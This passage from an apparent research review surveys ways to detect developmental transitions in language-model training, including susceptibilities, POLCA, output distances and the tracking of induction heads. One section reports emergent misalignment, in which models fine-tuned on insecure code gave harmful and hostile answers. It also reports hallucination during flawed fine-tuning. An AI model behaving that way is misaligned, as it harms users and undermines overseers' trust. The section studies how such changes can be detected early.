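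Suppose, for simplicity, the sampler moves only one head and visits three settings of its weights. At these settings, the average loss rises by 0.1, 0.2 and 0.3. The token is the second "cat" in a text that has already mentioned "the cat", and its loss is below average by 1.0, 0.6 and 0.2. Disturbing the head more therefore hurts this prediction more than predictions in general. The covariance between the rise in average loss and the token's loss relative to the average is about 0.027, so the susceptibility is −0.027. A negative value suggests that the head helps to predict the token. If the three gaps came in the opposite order, the susceptibility would be +0.027, which suggests that the head works against this prediction.

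Apart from a scaling factor, the quantity approximates how fast the head's weight-refined LLC would change if the token became slightly more common after that context. Because it is a correlation under random disturbances, it suggests which heads take part in a prediction but not what they compute.

### A fin made of spaces

*Embryology of a Language Model* computes susceptibilities for the same 3-million-parameter transformer. It samples 20,000 tokens from each of 13 collections of text, which gives a matrix with 260,000 rows, one for each token in its context, and 16 columns, one for each head. To show the matrix's structure, the paper uses UMAP, which maps the rows into a few dimensions and places similar rows close together, and presents two-dimensional views of the result.

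The points on the map are coloured by eight kinds of token, such as word endings, numbers and repeated phrases. By the end of training, the map is long and thin, and the colours form bands. A token's position along the length reflects whether the heads in general favour or oppose it. Its position across the thickness partly reflects the induction circuit, whose heads favour repeated phrases that most other heads oppose. The band of repeated phrases separated from the rest between steps 9,000 and 17,500, when the induction heads were forming, so the method recovered an event the team already knew about.

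They then looked for other large changes in the map and noticed the spacing tokens, which include spaces, tabs and line breaks. Early in training, these were scattered along the body. By step 9,000, some had formed a separate cluster, which later rejoined the body as a projection the team named the spacing fin. Its tokens are mostly spaces that follow other spaces. Tokens further out along the fin tend to follow longer runs of spaces, and some at the edge follow hundreds.

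Wang, Baker and colleagues infer that the model distinguishes spaces by how many came before and that it has some structure for counting them. The first inference is stronger than the second, because a response that varies with the length of a run need not come from a counter. For example, a head that spreads its attention over all the preceding spaces would also behave differently as they accumulated. The researchers say they lack a complete mechanistic explanation, and the structure does not obviously belong to a small set of heads. It is a promising target for circuit analysis, though there is less evidence for it than for the multigram circuit.

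The finding also relied more on human categories than the map suggests. The matrix is computed without labels, but one of the eight colours the team had chosen in advance was for "spacing". A structure that cut across the colours would have been harder to notice. The tokenizer also matters because it leaves many spaces as separate tokens instead of attaching them to words.

### Could the map be misleading?

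UMAP tends to distort distances between groups and makes the density of points look more even than it is. It can also create false clusters if it uses too few neighbours for each point. Wang, Baker and colleagues varied this number from 15 to the equivalent of 8,000 and dismissed any feature that did not appear in every version. They also checked their main observations against average susceptibilities for each kind of token, which do not depend on the map.

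The first three principal components account for 98.4% of the variance in the final matrix, but the fin is not visible in them, so the information that separates it lies in the remaining 1.6%. A team that plotted only those three components, a more familiar projection than UMAP, would have missed the fin. However, UMAP can make a small variation look prominent, so the fin's size on the map is not evidence of its importance to the model. Measuring how much the loss rises when an intervention disrupts the structure would be a better guide.

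Four training runs with different initial weights all ended with a spacing fin and a similar overall arrangement, even though different heads took on the induction roles. During training, however, the spacing tokens separated from the main body in only two of the runs. A team that used this separation as its signal would have flagged no change in the other two, even though they ended with the same structure.

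### Hundreds of patterns from a single checkpoint

The fin is visible in the final checkpoint, so it could have been found without the earlier ones. But the team noticed it because of the earlier checkpoints, which also showed roughly when it formed. Finding the multigram circuit depended more on the training history, because the clue was a fall in the coefficients of heads that still looked important for multigrams at the end of training.

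Gordon, Baker and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Spectroscopy*, studied a single trained checkpoint without using the training history. They computed susceptibilities for 780,000 tokens in Pythia-14M, a language model with 14 million parameters. They then linked each token to the others with the most similar susceptibilities and searched for groups with many internal links and few external ones, rather than relying on a visual map.

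This procedure found 510 clusters. Some separate different uses of the same symbol, such as an asterisk for multiplication and an asterisk that marks italics. Others group different tokens with the same role, such as "will", "must" and "should" after a subject. A language model, Claude Opus 4.5, proposed a description for each cluster, and the researchers reviewed the descriptions. In most of 30 randomly sampled clusters, a single theme fitted more than 90% of the tokens.

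The team compared the clusters with the output of a more established method, sparse autoencoders, which are networks trained to break a model's activations into separate features. Of the 510 clusters, 259 matched a feature that an autoencoder had found in the larger Pythia-70M. These matches support the claim that the clusters reflect real patterns, but they also mean that about half of the clusters duplicate what another tool could find. The exact share is hard to interpret because the models and methods differ.

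The clusters also remained coherent when Gordon and colleagues used susceptibilities from larger Pythia models, up to 1.4 billion parameters. A new search of those models found only 241 to 358 clusters, which may be due more to the difficulty of sampling and clustering than to the models themselves.

These clusters describe distinctions the model makes, such as between two uses of a bracket, but they don't identify the circuits responsible. Researchers could use them to study development by repeating the search at successive checkpoints. The paper's theory predicts that a model's response to a pattern stays near zero until the model develops structure for that pattern, and grows after that. A new cluster would then show roughly when that structure developed and what kind of text it involves.

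### Growing and blocking a circuit

If susceptibilities show which data shape which parts of a network, researchers should be able to use them in reverse. Wang and Murfet (2026), in *Patterning*, tried to choose training data that would produce a desired internal change. For a small change in the data, *dh*, the predicted change in a set of internal measurements is

*d*μ = χ *dh*,

where χ is now the whole matrix of susceptibilities. To obtain a target change, they invert the relation with a pseudoinverse, χ†, which gives the smallest suitable change in the data:

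*dh* = χ† *d*μ(target).

Their first experiment used the 3-million-parameter transformer. The second principal component of its susceptibilities pairs the induction circuit with a group of tokens, many of them repeated technical terms. The researchers multiplied the weight of these tokens in the loss by 0, 1, 2 or 4 and trained four models from scratch at each setting. A weight of 0 almost entirely prevented induction heads from forming, and higher weights made them form sooner and become stronger. Models with the ordinary weight usually had one induction head, sometimes two, while those with a weight of 4 often had three.

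This is causal evidence that the component captured data important for the circuit. It is weaker evidence that susceptibilities are needed to find such data, since a simple filter for repeated phrases might have had the same effect. The suppressed models would also make it easy to test whether the boundaries on the whole-model LLC curve depend on the induction circuit.

Wang and Murfet also report stunting the spacing fin and growing a similar fin for brackets by changing the training data. They treat these as sanity checks. The results suggest that the fin is a response to the data and not just an artefact of the map, but don't explain how the fin works.

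The second main experiment had no obvious filter. Small transformers learned to judge whether a string of parentheses was correctly nested. The training data left out strings such as "))((", which have equal numbers of opening and closing parentheses but are not nested. A model could therefore score perfectly on the training data either by checking the nesting or by counting each kind of parenthesis. Its answers on the omitted strings showed which rule it had learned.

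The researchers used susceptibilities from 30 trained models to find examples that should raise the LLC of one solution more than the other. They added synthetic examples of each type to the training data and trained 100 new models on each version. With the original data, average accuracy on the omitted strings was 31%. With examples chosen to make the nesting rule more complex, accuracy fell to 0.4% and all 100 models learned to count. With examples chosen to make counting more complex, accuracy rose to 50%.

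The last result was in the intended direction, but it came about in an unexpected way. The added examples were supposed to raise the LLC of the counting solution. Instead they lowered the LLC of both solutions, with a larger drop for nesting. Wang and Murfet suggest that the change in the data may have been too large for an equation that assumes small shifts. The method still chose useful examples, but it incorrectly predicted their effect inside the models in one of two cases.

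In both experiments, the researchers measured susceptibilities on trained models and changed the data once, before new training began. Adjusting the data during training, which they leave to future work, would make more direct use of developmental information, because the effect of an example can depend on when the model sees it.

### When an example helps and when it harms

Lee, Smith and colleagues (2025), in *Influence Dynamics and Stagewise Data Attribution*, studied this dependence on time. Training data attribution asks how much each training example affects a model's behaviour, and most methods give one answer for the whole run. Their measure replaces the network part in a susceptibility with another example:

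influence of *i* on *j* = −Cov[ℓᵢ(*w*), ℓⱼ(*w*)].

A negative value means that giving example *i* more weight would lower the loss on example *j*. The measure locates a change in the data instead of in the network's weights.

The theory predicts that influence can peak during a phase transition in the strict, Bayesian sense. Suppose an old solution has posterior probability π and a new one has 1 − π, and the average losses on examples i and j differ between the solutions by Δᵢ and Δⱼ. The covariance then includes the term π(1 − π)ΔᵢΔⱼ. If both losses differ by 2, this term is 1 when the solutions are equally likely, but only 0.04 when one has 99% of the probability. The largest peaks should involve the examples whose losses differ most between the solutions, so these examples could help a team work out what had changed.

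Lee and colleagues tested this on a two-layer linear network that learns the properties of animals and plants. It first separates animals from plants, then mammals from birds, then individual species. While the network is learning the first distinction, the example "dog" helps it learn about "sparrow", because both are animals. Later, when it is learning to tell mammals from birds, the same example hinders its learning about "sparrow". The peaks in influence came when the network began to learn a new distinction.

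Retraining without one example produced similar curves. The researchers also removed an example for only a short part of training, which had the largest effect at the peak of the example's measured influence. This is unusually direct evidence that the measure identified when the example mattered and not just that it mattered.

The derivation assumes a posterior spread over two solutions, but the practical estimate uses a sampler kept near one checkpoint, which may never reach the other solution. The peaks in the toy network show that the estimate can work despite this. In language models, Lee and colleagues found sudden changes in influence for tokens such as brackets and repeated phrases. These changes aligned with developmental stages that researchers had already described. Lee and colleagues propose using such changes to discover new transitions, which would be a harder test than matching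 known ones.

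## Detectors built from losses, outputs and gradients

Every detector described so far relies on a sampler that disturbs the weights around each checkpoint. A team can also look for changes in quantities that are easier to obtain and don't require singular learning theory, such as the losses on individual tokens, the model's outputs, its gradients and the weights themselves. But these all change throughout training, so the team has to work out which changes mark a new skill and which are ordinary drift.

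### One loss curve for each token

The simplest of these detectors uses thousands of per-token loss curves instead of the average loss. A team records the loss on each token in a fixed set at every checkpoint, then groups the tokens whose curves have similar shapes. If the losses in one group drop together, the team flags the interval when they drop, and the tokens in the group give a clue to what the model learned.

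In *Hidden Breakthroughs in Language Model Training* (2025), Kangaslahti, Rosenfeld and Saphra tried this on a small transformer that adds two three-digit numbers. Grouping the curves mostly separated the output digits by position, because the loss on each digit followed a different course. It barely separated digits that needed a carry from those that didn't. The best group was 51% carries, but with random numbers, a little under half of the tens and hundreds digits receive a carry anyway.

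A token's loss curve is hard to interpret when the token depends on several skills. To predict a tens digit, for example, the model has to add two digits and check for a carry from the units column, and the loss curve mixes the two skills. Eric Michaud and co-workers had earlier called such tokens polygenic. Two skills that the model learns at the same time are also hard to tell apart, because their tokens end up in a single group.

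### How POLCA splits a loss

Saphra had earlier argued for studying checkpoints but left researchers to choose which ones. Kangaslahti, Rosenfeld and Saphra later developed a detector, Projection Oriented Loss Change Allocation (POLCA), which divides each token's loss among directions in weight space. A direction specifies how far each weight moves relative to the others. The method assumes that a model acquires a skill largely by moving its weights in one direction. The loss on a token that needs two skills should then drop twice, once along each skill's direction.

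1. At regularly spaced checkpoints, find the direction in which the average loss curves most sharply, leaving out directions already chosen. This is the leading eigenvector of the Hessian after that exclusion.
2. For each token, each direction *b* and each pair of successive checkpoints, estimate how much of the change in loss came from movement along *b*:

   (*b* · ∇ℓ)(*b* · Δ*w*) + ½*c*(*b* · Δ*w*)².

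Here ∇ℓ is the gradient of the token's loss, Δ*w* is the change in the weights, and *c* is the curvature of the token's loss along *b*, which the method approximates from the curvature of the average loss.
3. Add these amounts up from the start of training to get a projected loss curve for each token along each direction.
4. Discard any direction along which the average projected loss rose over the whole run, since weights often bounce back and forth in the steepest directions without the model learning anything. For each remaining direction, discard the tokens whose own projected loss rose.
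5. Cluster the remaining curves separately for each direction, so one token can belong to several clusters.

Suppose the weights move by 0.2 along the first direction and by −0.1 along the second between two checkpoints. If the gradient of a token's loss is −3 along the first and −2 along the second, and curvature is negligible, the first movement lowers the loss by 0.6 and the second raises it by 0.2. The ordinary loss curve shows only the net fall of 0.4, while POLCA shows the two contributions separately.

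The team used only 50 directions for the addition model, which has 9.5 million weights, so the changes in loss along them need not add up to the full change. A direction can also involve every weight, so finding one doesn't show which attention heads to examine.

### Carrying a digit

Kangaslahti and colleagues trained the three-layer addition model for 10,000 steps, added a new direction every 200 steps, and followed 5,000 output digits. One of the two leading directions produced a cluster for the thousands digit, and the other produced a cluster that was 90% carries. They then compared several ways of splitting the loss by the purest carry cluster each produced.

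| What the clusters were built from | Carries in the purest cluster | Share of all carries it caught | Clusters with a "hidden breakthrough" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary token losses | 51% | 77% | 0% |
| Loss changes split by individual weight | 79% | 77% | 2% |
| Squared gradients along POLCA's directions | 66% | 95% | 28% |
| POLCA | 97% | 74% | 36% |
| POLCA with random directions | 90% | 66% | 3% |
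| POLCA with checkpoints in shuffled order | 86% | 70% | 30% |

The purity scores favour methods that produce many clusterings. Ordinary losses give a single clustering, whereas POLCA gives one for each direction and the table reports the best cluster among all of them. The extra clusterings can't explain POLCA's whole advantage, because the methods using individual weights and squared gradients also had up to 50 clusterings each. The team also chose its directions and clustering settings partly for how well they worked on this task. Random directions did surprisingly well, so most of the gain in purity seems to come from splitting the loss by direction at all, and comparatively little from the computationally intensive choice of directions.

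The last column matters more for detection, and there the choice of directions makes a large difference. The average loss levels off at around step 1,000, and a hidden breakthrough is one that comes later. To date a breakthrough, the team takes the time *t* at which

[*f*(*t* + 100) − *f*(*t*)] − [*f*(*t*) − *f*(*t* − 100)]

is largest, where *f* is a token's loss curve, and averages these times over the cluster. The paper describes this as the start of a breakthrough. For a loss that falls, however, the expression is largest where the drop levels off, so it is better read as the end.

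A more serious problem is that even a curve with no abrupt change has a sharpest bend. A loss that declined steadily with a little noise would get an almost random date, which in a 10,000-step run would usually fall after step 1,000. The 36% is therefore the share of clusters whose sharpest bend came late, and some of those bends may be slight. The low figure for random directions shows that late bends are concentrated in the high-curvature directions. Setting a minimum size for a breakthrough in advance would show how many of the late bends were abrupt.

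### Grammar in Wikipedia text

The second experiment had no list of correct answers. The team trained a three-layer model with 40 million weights on English Wikipedia for 14,000 steps and followed 12,600 tokens. They labelled clusters automatically by the parts of speech of each token and the three before it. A label counted as simple if one or two parts of speech covered at least 70% of the cluster at one of these positions. Of 30 directions, 26 passed the filter, and 22 of those had at least one cluster with a simple label.

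The researchers then read the examples nearest the centre of each cluster and refined the labels by hand. One cluster contained predictions of "to" and "from" after the first clause of a sentence. Along another direction, the projected losses of two clusters moved in opposite ways. One cluster held appositives, which are noun phrases that rename the noun before them, and the other held similar-looking phrases such as items in a list. This suggests that for a time the model improved on one construction at the expense of the other. When the researchers clustered ordinary losses instead, they found breakthroughs only very early in training, and the only skill they could identify was finishing nouns made of several tokens.

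This comes closer to discovery than the carrying result, because nobody had told the method to look for appositives. But the labels describe text, and nobody intervened on the network to find out what had changed inside it. Kangaslahti and colleagues also say that the unlabelled clusters probably contain skills that parts of speech can't express. And since a few parts of speech account for most English words, random groups of tokens would sometimes get a simple label too. Counting how often this happens would show how impressive 22 out of 26 is.

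If breakthroughs occur throughout training, as the paper concludes, then much of what a model learns does arrive in transitions, which was the hope behind the original agenda. But this also complicates the two-step method, because even two clusters from each of 22 directions would give a team 44 sets of curves to examine instead of a short list of intervals. POLCA would then be more useful as a guide to what changed in an interval that a coarser detector had already marked.

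### Hidden states fitted to whole runs

A coarser detector can summarise the weights and ignore individual tokens. In *Latent State Models of Training Dynamics* (2023), Michael Hu and co-workers trained the same network from several random starting points, computed a few metrics from the weights at every checkpoint, and fitted a hidden Markov model to them. In this kind of statistical model, the measurements depend on which of a few unseen states a process is in. Each state has its own typical values for the metrics, and the chance of moving to another state depends only on the current one. A boundary is a checkpoint where the most likely state changes.

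Fitting all the runs together labels boundaries consistently across runs, so a team can see whether two runs went through the same states in the same order. Hu and co-workers used this to identify detours, which are states that slowed learning and that only some runs entered. A team can detect a detour without knowing anything about the task, but still has to examine the network to work out why a run took it.

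For *PolyPythias* (2025), Oskar van der Wal and co-workers added 45 training runs to the public Pythia language models, giving ten runs at each of five sizes, which is unusually good material for this approach. They compared performance, internal representations and the movement of the weights, and found that training was largely stable across runs, with some exceptions. The hidden states are most useful here for spotting a run that differed from the others. They are less useful for choosing an interval to study in a normal run, because identifying a stable phase doesn't show what the model learned during it.

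*Curriculum Learning for LLM Pretraining* (2026) used the method to compare models that saw the training data in different orders. It computed 14 metrics describing the size of the weights and the spectral structure of the weight matrices, selected a model with five states, and held those states fixed while comparing how long the models spent in each. The number of states determines how detailed this comparison is, and the paper doesn't treat the states themselves as discoveries.

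A hidden Markov model divides a run into states whether or not the run has natural divisions. If the only metric is the overall size of the weights, and it climbs steadily from 10 to 50, a five-state model will cut the climb into segments and report four boundaries, although nothing happened at any of them. Such steady growth is common. In the experiment with the mouse and the cheese, the size of the weights rose smoothly while the agent switched strategies. A team would need to check that the metrics jump at a boundary before studying it.

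### Distances between successive outputs

Weights can also change a great deal without affecting what a model does, so there is reason to look at its outputs. Arnold and Schäfer (2024), in *Phase Transitions in the Output Distribution of Large Language Models*, adapted a technique that physicists use to find phase transitions when they don't know which property of a material to watch. The technique measures how far apart two probability distributions are. A team can estimate this distance for two checkpoints from their next-token probabilities, without grading any answers.

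One common distance is half the sum of the absolute differences in probability. If one checkpoint answers a prompt with "yes" 90% of the time and "no" 10% of the time, and the next checkpoint splits evenly, the distance is 0.4. When the distance is plotted over training, a peak marks an interval in which the outputs changed unusually fast. Arnold and Schäfer argue that the approach can find transitions nobody has thought of. However, it detects only changes that affect the model's outputs on the chosen prompts. It also gives equal weight to every kind of change, so a model that starts writing longer answers may produce a higher peak than one that learns to deceive.

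Hong and Hong (2025), in *Evidence of Phase Transitions in Small Transformer-Based Language Models*, used more specific statistics. They trained a character-level model with 3.6 million weights on Shakespeare and measured the text it generated, including the average word length, the number of real and invented words, and how closely word counts followed a standard random distribution. Several of these measures shifted together as the output changed from fragments to coherent words, while the loss stayed smooth. Their shifting together is weaker evidence than it appears, because all the measures describe the same generated text. Once a model starts spelling words correctly, its word lengths and vocabulary have to change too. The choice of word statistics also partly determined what kind of change the study could find.

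### The shape of a trajectory

*The Developmental Landscape of In-Context Learning* (Hoogland, Wang and colleagues, 2024), the first version of their study of two small transformers, also uses outputs for its second detector. The researchers recorded each checkpoint's outputs on a fixed set of inputs, which gave one very long list of numbers per checkpoint. They used principal component analysis to reduce each list to three coordinates, so the run became a curve in three dimensions. They then smoothed the curve and looked for places where it turned sharply or seemed to circle a fixed point.

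A turn in a two-dimensional projection of the curve can be an artifact of the projection. The team therefore required turns to occur at the same time in all three pairs of coordinates and to share a centre, which they called a form. A form is a possible set of outputs, *f*\*. Around the turn, the squared distance between the model's outputs and *f*\* stays almost constant, since its first three derivatives with respect to time are zero. The researchers suggest that *f*\* may be a heuristic, a rough rule that the model approaches quickly and then moves around as it learns the exceptions.

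In the language model, the forms appeared at steps 7,000 and 17,700, close to the LLC boundaries at 6,500 and 17,000. No form corresponded to the boundaries at 900 and 8,500. In the regression model, four forms appeared, at steps 2,500, 34,500, 106,100 and 168,900. The first three loosely match LLC boundaries at 1,000, 40,000 and 126,000. The fourth matches no boundary, and Hoogland and colleagues took it as a hint of a further substage.

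The team could read a form directly because it consists of outputs. At the first form in the language model, the most strongly favoured predictions were mostly tokens that begin with a space, so the heuristic amounted to ending the current word and starting a new one. At the second, the extreme values fell on repeated sequences of the kind that induction heads complete. This is an advantage over the LLC, which doesn't indicate what changed, but the researchers already knew about induction and were ready to recognise it.

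The technique has well-known artefacts. Joseph Antognini and Jascha Sohl-Dickstein showed that principal component analysis turns a high-dimensional random walk into smooth waves. The first coordinate follows half a cosine wave over the run, and the second follows a full one. Since cos 2θ = 2cos²θ − 1, plotting one against the other gives a parabola that bends halfway through the run. An analyst could easily mistake this bend for a developmental event, even though a random walk has no such events.

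In a random walk, the share of variance each component explains falls with the square of its rank, so the first three explain about 61%, 15% and 7%. The language model's figures were similar, at 56%, 15% and 7%, so the shares alone are no evidence that the curve reflects anything except drift. Olsson and her co-workers had seen a similar bend in models of up to 13 billion parameters, but drift would produce one at any size.

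Hoogland and colleagues treat random drift as the null hypothesis and offer several reasons to reject it. The waves appear in only some parts of training, and the turns coincide across all three pairs of coordinates. The distance to each form, computed without smoothing, has the flat bottom that the definition requires. A bend at step 7,000 of 50,000 is far from the halfway point, although a run whose outputs changed fastest at the start would bend early without any special event. The strongest evidence against drift is still that the second form contains induction patterns. A useful test would be to run the same search on simulated random walks that slow down at the same rate as the real run, and count the forms it finds.

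Widely spaced checkpoints can also make a gradual change look abrupt. Hoogland and colleagues used more checkpoints and found that the apparent sharp corner in the 2022 study of induction heads was a smooth curve.

### Gradients and curvature

Gradients show where training is pushing the weights, so a sudden reorganisation might be visible in them before it affects the outputs. In *Finite-Size Gradient Transport in Large Language Model Pretraining*, Wang and Du (2026) borrow a method from the physics of avalanches. They place a model's weights on a random graph and give each one a load equal to its gradient. Any weight whose load is among the largest 10% passes on 30% of it to its neighbours, which may push them over the same threshold. This continues until no weight is above the threshold, and the size of the cascade is the total number of times a weight passed on load. Across models of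 different sizes, the cascade size grows roughly as *N* to the power *D*, where *N* is the number of weights.

In earlier experiments on small networks that learn arithmetic or logical rules, *D* crossed 1 close to the moment of delayed generalisation, so it could serve as a marker. Wang and Du then measured *D* during the pretraining of two families of language models, one with four sizes and the other with five. After the first steps, *D* stayed near 1 for most of training, with no sharp crossing. Other features of the cascades differed between the families, but they did not replace the crossing as a way to pick out moments. Computing a single value of *D* also requires several model sizes at the same training step, which makes the method awkward for a team with one run.

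This negative result is useful because most evidence for detectors comes from small tasks with one dramatic change. A marker that works on those tasks can disappear when many things change at once.

Kalra, Gagnon-Audet and colleagues (2026), in *A Scalable Measure of Loss Landscape Curvature for Analyzing the Training Dynamics*, present a curvature measure that can be used on large models. The measure, called critical sharpness, is two divided by the smallest learning rate at which the next weight update would raise the loss. They track it across public checkpoints of OLMo-2, including those of a model with 7 billion parameters.

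Sharpness closely follows the learning-rate schedule, which makes it hard to use for detection. In Kalra and colleagues' GPT-style models, sharpness fell while the learning rate warmed up, held steady while the rate was constant, and rose when the rate decayed. A program that looked for bends in the sharpness curve would mostly find the planned changes in the learning rate. To find anything else, a team would have to compare the curve with the one expected from the schedule alone. This is not a drawback for Kalra and colleagues' own uses of the measure, which are diagnosing instability and choosing data mixtures.

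### A jump between two checkpoints

Song, Li and colleagues (2026), in *A phase diagram for training and inference in language models*, report an event that appears much sharper. They ran 96 long documents through various models and described the internal representations at each layer with two numbers. The first measures how far a document's tokens are from those of other documents, relative to the spread of tokens within the document. The second estimates how many directions the tokens vary in. Plotted on these two measures, eight trained models from five families all settled into the same region in their deeper layers, while most untrained networks drifted away from it.

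They then followed the training of Pythia-1.4B. Almost none of its deep-layer representations lay in the region at step 256, but the vast majority did at step 512. Over the same interval, a measure of how much each layer-to-layer movement depends on the previous one fell to nearly zero. Song and colleagues interpret the change as a phase transition and compare it with the onset of grokking and the formation of induction heads.

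The checkpoints are too far apart to show how abrupt the change was. The study used 19 of the 154 public checkpoints from a single run, and the public set contains nothing between steps 256 and 512, so the representations may have crossed in ten steps or moved gradually over all 256. The study's counting method also makes the change look more abrupt. If thousands of points drift together across a border, the fraction on the far side can rise from almost zero to almost one while each point moves only a short distance. The second quantity comes from the same trajectories, so its drop is not independent confirmation.

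The fraction alone would also have been misleading at the start of the run. The deep-layer representations happened to lie inside the region at step 0, had left it by the next checkpoints, and later returned. Song and colleagues needed the second quantity to tell the untrained network from a trained one.

The interval is still a reasonable candidate for closer study. Steps 256 to 512 lie within the first 0.4% of the run, so someone could retrain that part with little compute, save every step, and repeat it from several starting points. Nobody has yet identified which heads changed in the interval or which tokens the model began to predict better. Pythia trains on about two million tokens per step, so the jump came at roughly 0.5 to 1.1 billion tokens. Induction heads formed later than that in the 2022 study, so this is probably a different event.

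### Fine-tuning that spreads misbehaviour

Fine-tuning is a better setting for comparing internal and behavioural change, because runs are short and researchers can save almost every step. It can also produce a change that matters for safety, known as emergent misalignment. In 2025, Jan Betley and co-workers fine-tuned language models to write insecure code without warning the user. The models then gave harmful or hostile answers to questions unrelated to code.

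Turner, Soligo and colleagues looked for the moment this happens in *Model Organisms for Emergent Misalignment* (2025). They produced the effect with a very small adapter, a set of extra weights that training adjusts while the original model stays fixed. In its simplest form the adapter is two vectors, one that reads a single direction in the model's activations and one that writes a single direction back. During training, the adapter's direction turned sharply within a narrow window, near a peak in gradient size. Misaligned answers increased more gradually, but when the researchers amplified the adapter's effect at each checkpoint, misalignment appeared abruptly at about the time of the turn.

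The amplification test indicates that the curves don't coincide by chance, and that the adapter had learned the harmful direction before its effect was strong enough to show fully in ordinary answers. A team that watched only those answers would have noticed the problem later.

In *Decomposing Behavioral Phase Transitions in LLMs* (2025), Julian Arnold and Niels Lörch used model outputs to study the timing. They measured distances between output distributions during fine-tuning, then estimated how much of the total change could be accounted for by particular aspects of the answers, such as alignment and verbosity. A language model graded the answers on each aspect. For example, if the total distance between two checkpoints is 0.5 and the share of misaligned answers rises from 5% to 25%, the distance in alignment alone is 0.2, so alignment captures 40% of the change. This method partly solves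 the problem that output distances treat all changes alike, but it requires choosing the aspects in advance.

They found that the behavioural transition came later than the peak in the gradient would suggest. Together, the two studies give some support to the hope that internal signals precede changes in behaviour. But both used runs in which the researchers expected misalignment. A peak in the gradient doesn't show what the model is learning, and harmless fine-tuning may produce similar peaks. Whether the lead time is useful in practice would depend on the number of false alarms across a large set of harmless runs.

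*An Emergent Mirage* (2026) extends the measurement to models that go through cycles of harmful and corrective fine-tuning. It compares the direction of the adapter's weights between checkpoints and treats abrupt turns as possible signs of misalignment or recovery. Turns are harder to interpret here because switching from harmful to corrective data immediately changes the gradient, so some of the turn would occur even if the model's broader behaviour stayed the same.

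Other studies track behaviour directly and show how much time there would be for a warning. *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (2026) fine-tuned several large models on insecure code for 40 steps and tested saved checkpoints for both coding skill and misalignment. On average, the models had acquired 93% of the skill before misalignment appeared. In five of the seven runs that became misaligned, stopping early would have avoided the misalignment and kept at least 90% of the skill. One DeepSeek-V3.1 run had learned the whole task by step 8, its last safe checkpoint. The study found these checkpoints by testing for misalignment itself, so it shows that a useful window exists but not that a general detector would find it.

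Different kinds of misbehaviour also appear at different times. *Emergent Misalignment* tested every checkpoint of Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct as it trained on flawed medical or mathematical data. Hallucination, the confident invention of facts, rose almost immediately, and in the medical runs malicious answers came later. An early rise in hallucination might therefore serve as a warning, but a team would have to test the model's behaviour to see it. The different timings also weaken the idea that a model becomes misaligned at a single moment, since that moment depends on which behaviour a team counts as misalignment.

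Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026), in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, give a reason not to expect too much from early stopping. They varied the learning schedule in search of runs that learned the narrow task equally well but stayed better aligned in general, and found no strong examples. This is compatible with the 93% figure, because stopping early leaves a model with a higher training loss. Much of the harm may come in while the model learns the last few per cent of the task. Zhang and colleagues also found that a model's activations on the test questions, recorded before any narrow fine-tuning, could predict how well aligned its answers to particular questions would be afterwards, so a team could learn something about the outcome for those questions before fine-tuning begins.

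## Following a skill or circuit chosen in advance

Hypothesis-driven tracking, such as testing every checkpoint of a fine-tuning run for misalignment, is the main alternative to detecting changes first. Researchers first described several of the events now used to check detectors, including the formation of induction heads, by tracking them this way.

### Induction heads in 34 models

Olsson, Elhage and colleagues (2022), in *In-context Learning and Induction Heads*, analysed 34 transformers during training, the largest with 13 billion parameters. In earlier work they had read the mechanism of an induction head from the weights of a two-layer model, so they knew what to look for. They gave every head the prefix-matching score that Hoogland and colleagues later borrowed. They also measured in-context learning, the ability they thought these heads produced, as the loss on the 500th token minus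 the loss on the 50th. Early in training, the longer context reduced the loss by less than 0.15 nats. Between roughly 2.5 and 5 billion training tokens, this gain grew to about 0.4 nats, so the model gave the correct token about 1.5 times as much probability late in the text as near the start. The gain then stayed near 0.4 nats for the rest of training, in models of very different sizes. Induction heads and the small bump in the loss appeared while the gain was growing. One-layer models, which can't form induction heads, had neither the bump nor the large gain.

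Two changes in the same window may share a cause without one causing the other. Olsson and colleagues suggest that the shared cause could be models learning at this point to combine layers in general, which would make induction heads possible along with many other mechanisms. The timing is also coarse for the large models, because the team saved checkpoints only each time the number of training steps doubled. As a result, most of these models had a single checkpoint inside the window.

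The team therefore changed the architecture. The modified models could mix each key with the one before it, which does the job of the previous-token head:

new *k*ⱼ = σ(α) *k*ⱼ + (1 − σ(α)) *k*ⱼ₋₁,

where each head learns its own α, and σ turns it into a fraction between 0 and 1. One layer is now enough for induction. One-layer models with this change did show the sudden gain, and two-layer models showed it earlier than usual. Learning to combine layers can't explain a gain in a model that has only one.

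The team also removed heads from trained models. In small models without multi-layer perceptrons, almost all in-context learning depended on the induction heads. The team had no such results for its largest models, where the evidence remains mostly correlational.

The researchers could make the event happen earlier because they knew which step in the mechanism was hard for a model to learn. A detector would not have led directly to either experiment, because a bend in an LLC curve doesn't show which architectural change would shift it.

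### Measures taken from a finished mechanism

Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, analysed a finished network and then used what they had learned to study its training. The network, a one-layer transformer, added two numbers modulo 113, so totals wrapped round at 113 as hours do on a clock. It trained on 30% of the 12,769 possible pairs. It soon memorised these, but grokking, the jump in accuracy on the remaining pairs, came only after about 10,000 epochs (passes through the training data).

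The finished network turns addition into rotation. It represents each input as a set of angles, adds the angles, and scores each possible answer *c* by approximately

Σ αₖ cos(*w*ₖ(*a* + *b* − *c*)), with *w*ₖ = 2π*k*/113,

where the sum runs over five "key frequencies", *k* = 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52, and αₖ is the weight on each. Every cosine equals 1 when *c* is correct. One frequency would not separate the answers well, since with *k* = 14 alone an answer that is off by 8 scores 0.998. If all five count equally, that answer scores about 1.4 and the correct one scores 5.

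This formula explained 95% of the variation in the network's output scores. Removing any key frequency from the outputs raised the loss considerably, while keeping only the key frequencies lowered it by 70%.

Nanda and colleagues then built two progress measures. The restricted loss, computed from only the key frequencies in a checkpoint's outputs, shows how well the rotation method already works. The excluded loss, computed on the training pairs with only those frequencies removed, shows how much the network still relies on memory.

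The network memorised its training pairs until epoch 1,400. Over the next 8,000 epochs, the ordinary training and test losses stayed flat, but the restricted loss began to fall and the excluded loss rose. The network was building the rotation method and coming to depend on it even for pairs it had memorised. The test loss dropped suddenly after epoch 9,400, when the circuit had already formed and weight decay was removing the memorised solution.

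This is the strongest case for hypothesis-driven tracking, because the measures both revealed a gradual change and explained it. But they depend on the frequencies the finished network uses, so nobody could have computed them during training. The paper also says that the analysis took a lot of manual work, that the measures apply only to small networks on this one task, and that they cannot predict when the sudden improvement will come.

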